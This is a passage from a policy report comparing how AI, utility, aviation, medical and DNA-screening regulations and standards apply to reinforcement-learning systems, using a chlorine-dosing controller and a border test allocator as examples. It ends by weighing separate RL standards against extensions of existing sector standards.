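The standards closer to that question are less advanced. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC sent out *AI Risk Management* (2026) for comment in May. In September, Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, still listed it as under development, along with the standard on trustworthiness. To speed things up, CEN and CENELEC (2025) had decided that AI standards could skip the final vote if the comment stage went well, leaving the comments to be dealt with in the next version. A utility could therefore be following a standard with known weaknesses that have not yet been fixed.

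### Electricity, water and process plants

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory standards for the bulk power grid. NERC and its regional bodies audit compliance, and the US energy regulator supervises them. The standards require certified operators in control rooms and security tests before changes to the most critical control systems, but they have no special rules for learned policies. If a grid company retrains an RL assistant without changing any other software, it must decide whether the new neural network weights count as a change that needs testing.

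Water law mostly regulates results, and state regulators apply the same limits to a reinforcement-learning policy, a conventional controller and a human operator. US rules for plants that treat river or lake water allow the chlorine leaving the plant to fall below 0.2 mg/L for no more than four hours. The upper limit is an annual average of 4 mg/L. If a plant sent out water at 10 mg/L for a whole day instead of its usual 0.8 mg/L, the annual average would rise by only about 0.025 mg/L. A day of severe underdosing would therefore break the rules, but the utility has to set its own limit for short overdoses.

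IEC 61511, the process industry's standard for safety functions, is voluntary but has some legal force in the US. Workplace-safety rules there require plants that hold large amounts of hazardous chemicals to follow "recognized and generally accepted good engineering practices", and the regulator accepts the American version of the standard as an example. The standard applies to the chlorine cut-off but not to the reinforcement-learning policy.

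For AI in machinery in the EU, the Omnibus took machinery out of the part of the AI Act that applies in full and directs the Commission to write equivalent requirements into machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. A supplier of packaged dosing equipment may have to check both laws, since the same unit could count as both machinery and part of the water supply.

### Aviation, medicine and DNA orders

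The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, has some of the most detailed guidance on the training process. Under its *learning assurance*, developers must show that they controlled errors in a model's requirements, data, training and testing. They must also define the conditions in which the model may operate. EASA's 2024 concept paper covers supervised learning and unsupervised learning, which finds patterns in unlabelled data, but leaves RL for later. An applicant with an RL agent for air traffic control would therefore have to adapt the guidance. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* (2026) requires new aviation rules on AI safety components to take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account, with aviation authorities still in charge of certification.

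US law exempts some decision-support software from medical device rules if doctors can independently review the basis for its recommendations. An RL dosing policy would have difficulty qualifying because each recommendation depends partly on estimates of what will happen after several later doses, which a doctor can't easily check at the bedside.

Where device rules do apply, a developer can give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a *predetermined change control plan*, which sets out the changes it expects to make, how it will test them and what could go wrong. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the developer can make those changes without a new application. Under a similar rule in the AI Act, changes to a system that keeps learning do not count as substantial modifications if the provider planned and documented them at the first assessment. Both rules suit scheduled retraining with a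 fixed set of tests better than a policy that changes unpredictably.

ISO 20688-2, a voluntary international standard, includes requirements for screening DNA orders and customers. A 2024 US framework required federally funded researchers to buy from companies that screen orders, but an executive order in May 2025 called for the framework to be revised or replaced. Britain published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024, and the European Commission proposed compulsory screening in December 2025 as part of a Biotech Act. These measures cover what a company screens for and how it responds, but none was written for a learned policy that decides which flagged orders reviewers see first.

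| Document | Force | Evidence required | Rules for learned sequential decisions | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Law, with high-risk duties still to start | Risk management, documentation, logs, accuracy and robustness | Only some rules for systems that keep learning | The provider, for both examples |
| M-25-21 | Binding on US federal agencies | Tests before use, impact assessment, monitoring | None specific to RL | The agency |
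| NERC standards | Mandatory sector standards | Records of compliance, tested changes, certified staff | None | NERC and regional bodies |
| US drinking-water rules | Law | Chlorine readings and water samples | None; limits apply to the water | Mostly state regulators |
| IEC 61511 | Voluntary, with some legal weight | Failure calculations and regular tests of safety functions | None | Plant owner and assessors |
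| EASA concept paper | Guidance | Controlled requirements, data, training and testing | RL left for later | EASA |
| FDA device rules | Law | Evidence of safety and effectiveness, and a plan for later changes if the developer wants one | No separate rules for RL | FDA, unless the software is exempt |
| ISO 20688-2 | Voluntary standard | Procedures for screening orders and customers | None | The company or a certifier |

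### What applies to the two examples

The grid, aviation and DNA documents apply to neither example. The others apply as follows, assuming a town or private company runs the water plant and a government agency runs the border tests.

| Document | Chlorine controller | Test allocator |
|---|---|---|
| Drinking-water law | Applies now, whoever sets the dose | Does not apply |
| EU AI Act | Probably high-risk from December 2027 | High-risk from December 2027 if it ranks individual travellers |
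| EU fundamental rights assessment | Not required | Required before use |
| EN 18286 | Helps the supplier organise its quality management | Same |
| M-25-21 | Does not apply | Probably applies at a US federal agency |
| IEC 61508 and 61511 | Apply to the cut-off if the utility adopts them | Poor fit, since the allocator controls no equipment |
| IEC 62443 | Useful for protecting pumps, probes and networks | Of little use; ordinary IT security matters more |
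| TR 5469 and draft TS 22440 | Useful for a cut-off that protects AI-controlled equipment | Poor fit |
| NIST profile and CISA guidance | Optional advice; NIST's is still at the planning stage | Mostly outside their subject |
| FDA device rules | Do not apply | Probably do not apply, since it chooses whom to test and makes no diagnosis |

Many more documents cover the controller than the allocator, because engineers have been writing standards for pumps and cut-offs for decades. The main requirements for the allocator come from laws about AI and individual rights. Those laws protect travellers from unfair treatment better than they protect the public from missed infections.

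### What the documents leave out

None of these documents sets a limit on how often a learned policy may cause harm. The SIL bands apply to safety functions, and drinking-water law limits chlorine in the water. A utility that wants to claim some safety credit for its policy has to choose a failure rate itself and persuade an assessor that the rate is low enough.

The AI Act's data rules also fit RL badly. They require suitable training, validation and testing data sets "whenever such data sets are used". A supplier of the chlorine policy could document years of plant records in detail but provide almost nothing about the simulator, where the policy was trained. The data stage of AMLAS-RL would close this gap.

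The Act addresses part of the allocator's selective-labels problem by requiring developers of high-risk systems that keep learning to reduce the risk that biased outputs affect later inputs. But it does not specify a remedy, such as random tests. An agency could formally comply by monitoring the fairness of its selections and still have no estimate of the infections it missed.

When several organisations are involved, some responsibility for safety can also go unassigned. Under the AI Act, the supplier assesses the system and the utility supervises its use. But safety at a particular plant depends on the supplier's knowledge of the reward formula and the discarded policies, as well as the utility's knowledge of the pipes, the weather and the night shift. A safety case for that plant would combine these facts, but no document in the table requires one for the policy.

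### Separate standards for RL, or additions to existing ones?

Supporters of separate standards can point out that AMLAS needed a separate version for RL and that EASA has left RL for later. A reviewer using a checklist for image classifiers would look for labelled data and an accuracy score, and might never ask whether an episode ends at midnight. A separate standard could require a review of the reward formula, tests on sequences longer than the training episodes, and a count of all the policies the developers trained.

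The case for extending existing standards is that a plant has to be safe as a whole. Its engineers already use IEC 61511 for the cut-off and IEC 62443 for the network, and a separate RL standard could give them a third set of terms for the same pump. Suppliers might also relabel their software to avoid the new standard, and it is already unclear whether some systems, such as Google's data-centre controller, count as RL. Few institutions have used RL long enough to know which tests predict good performance, so a detailed standard written now might require the wrong tests. Writing one could also take years, judging by TS 22440, whose worked examples were still a committee draft more than two years after TR 5469 appeared.

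For control policies, extending the sector standards seems the better choice because those standards already cover the equipment that provides most of the protection. A short supplement could add requirements for simulators, rewards, action sequences and retraining. It should apply to any controller that learned its rule from data, whatever the supplier calls it.

Triage has no established safety standard to extend, so a border agency needs new rules on how many tests to assign at random, how to estimate missed cases, how long a group may go untested, and when to return to a simpler method. These rules would be just as useful for an ordinary risk score or a list drawn up by an experienced officer, since both also miss cases in the groups they leave untested.
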